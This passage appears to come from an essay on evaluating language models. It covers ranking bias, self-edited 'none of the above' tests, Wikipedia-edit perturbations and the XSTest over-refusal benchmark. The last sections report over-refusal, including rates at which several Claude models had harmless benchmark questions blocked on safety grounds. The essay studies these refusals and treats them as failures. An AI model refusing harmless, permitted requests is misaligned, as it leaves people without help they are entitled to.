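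The effect on rankings is probably smaller. None of the 18 models was on the panel. Sixteen came out after the team had finished collecting questions, and the other two came out in the last week of collection. Only one panel model had to fail a question, even a weak one like Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so the test isn't limited to questions that every panel model fails. However, the panel models all came from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and their successors may share some of their weaknesses, so a model from another company would probably have a slight advantage.

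Kelly and colleagues' reference scores allow a rough comparison between successive models, although the study wasn't designed for this. GPT-5.5 has a family pass^4 of 51.7%, and GPT-6.2 Astra has 92.4%. That gap could exaggerate OpenAI's progress, because GPT-5.5 was on the panel and the questions were chosen partly based on its mistakes. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which wasn't on the panel, scored only 54.2%, so most of the improvement is probably real. The best model in November 2026 did much better on these questions than models had that summer.

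### Making "none of the above" correct

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested each model on questions it had edited itself. The model received a multiple-choice question it had already answered correctly and had to change it so that none of the listed options was right. For example, it could turn "What is 3 + 5?" into "What is 3 + 15?" and keep the options 8, 9 and 10. The model also added the option "none of the above". It then answered the edited question in a separate step.

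A second edit changed the question so that the option just before the original answer became correct. Mancoridis and Hitzig adjusted their scores for guessing. Converted back to ordinary percentages, the results for four of their ten models are:

| Model | Chose "none of the above" | Chose the newly correct option |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 36% | 57% |
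| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 60% |

Guessing would give about 20% in the first column and 25% in the second. The scores look very low for models that had answered all the originals correctly, but each has a standard error of 12 to 17 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 in the first column is probably real, but the differences in the second column could easily be due to chance. All four models are well behind the leaders of late 2026.

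A more basic problem is that a model can fail the test by either answering badly or editing badly. If GPT-5.2 meant to make every option wrong but left one correct, choosing that option would be right but would still count as a failure. Mancoridis and Hitzig checked a sample of outputs and found few problems with how the models followed the formatting instructions, but that check doesn't establish how many of the edited questions had the intended answer. Having people confirm the answers, or giving every model the same set of confirmed edits, would separate answering errors from editing errors.

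The measure also rewards agreement rather than accuracy. A model that misunderstands a concept in the same way when editing and answering can still get full marks. A contrast set avoids this because someone else supplies the correct answers. In a separate analysis, Mancoridis and Hitzig found that models with higher self-consistency across 12 such tests reproduced more of a set of medical mistakes that clinicians had validated. Within a single model, however, greater consistency on a medical concept didn't predict more mistakes about it.

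### Edits that nobody made for a test

Edits that annotators or language models make for a test may differ from the changes a model encounters in use. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) instead used edits that Wikipedia's contributors had made for their own reasons. Many reading comprehension tests take their passages from Wikipedia, which keeps every version of its articles. Wu and colleagues replaced the passages in nine such tests with later versions. They left the questions and answers unchanged, and kept a new passage only if it still contained the recorded answers to at least one question.

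These edits had little effect on older models on SQuAD, a test in which the answer is a phrase from the passage. The 16 models trained for it lost at most 1.5% of their overall score. Wu and colleagues then built two harder sets from cases where the edits had caused those models to make errors. On the first, which has 234 questions, GPT-4o fell from 93.2% with the original passages to 85.9% with the edited ones, although it had not been used to select the questions.

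That whole drop could come from edits that spoiled questions by removing the recorded answer, rather than from GPT-4o misreading the passages. When people checked 210 passages whose edits had led older models to fail, they could still find the correct answer in 86%. If the harder set has a similar share of spoiled questions, about 33 of its 234 are spoiled, while GPT-4o got only 17 fewer right after the edits.

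The type of edit mattered less than where it was made. Corrections to grammar and wording were common both where models failed and where they succeeded, and vandalism sometimes helped a model find the answer. But the sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 71.5% of the successful cases and only 34.5% of the failures. Someone designing a test by hand could record whether each edit changes that sentence.

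On DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic, 13 language models lost an average of 22% of their original score, compared with 4% on BoolQ and 5% on HotpotQA. Errors in the answer key may explain part of the loss on DROP. If a contributor corrects the length of a touchdown, the answer to a subtraction question changes, but the old number may still appear elsewhere in the passage and satisfy the filter. The human check covered only SQuAD, so it can't rule this out. The 13 models were also fairly small and are now old.

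Testing a current model this way would require passages that changed after its training data was collected, and people to answer the questions again. The test would then also measure whether the model answers from the new passage or repeats what it learned from the old one.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

Small edits can also test whether a model refuses the right requests. A model that refuses every question containing "kill" will refuse to help a would-be murderer, but it will also refuse a programmer who asks how to kill (stop) a Python process. Researchers call this mistake *over-refusal*. A test made up only of harmful requests can't detect it, because a model that refused everything would get full marks.

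Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) designed *XSTest* to measure whether models answer harmless prompts and refuse similar harmful ones. It has 250 harmless prompts in ten groups of 25. Some use words with a second, violent meaning, while others ask about historical events or the privacy of fictional characters. Another 200 prompts are worded similarly but are harmful. Replacing "a Python process" with "my neighbour" in the programmer's question gives such a pair.

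Like a contrast set, XSTest matches prompts that share an alarming word but call for different responses. It normally reports refusal rates for the safe and unsafe prompts separately, but scoring matched prompts as pairs would better show whether a model judges each request or only reacts to certain words.

Early results showed that the harmless prompts were necessary, because Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, refused more than a third of them outright. XSTest's prompts have been public since then, so a current model may have trained on them or on close copies. New edits of the prompts, like the new versions of GSM8K's questions, would show whether the model has learned to judge such requests or has only memorized the published ones.

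Humanity's First Exam gives some evidence of over-refusal in late 2026, since all of its questions are harmless. Among the 18 models, only Anthropic's had answers blocked on safety grounds:

| Model | Blocked runs | Families affected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.6% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.1% | 1.5% |

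Kelly and colleagues count Claude Opus 5.5's blocked runs as failures, reasoning that a model shouldn't refuse basic, harmless questions. Counting them as correct would raise its family pass^4 from 63.0% to 67.4%. The blocked runs fall in only six of the 136 families and make up a little over a third of the runs in those six, so the model answered most of the nearly identical requests in those families.

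These rates are probably much lower than the same models would show on new XSTest-style prompts, because Kelly and colleagues didn't write their questions to sound dangerous. The test also has no harmful counterparts to its harmless questions, so a model with no safeguards would match the OpenAI and Google models' record of no refusals.
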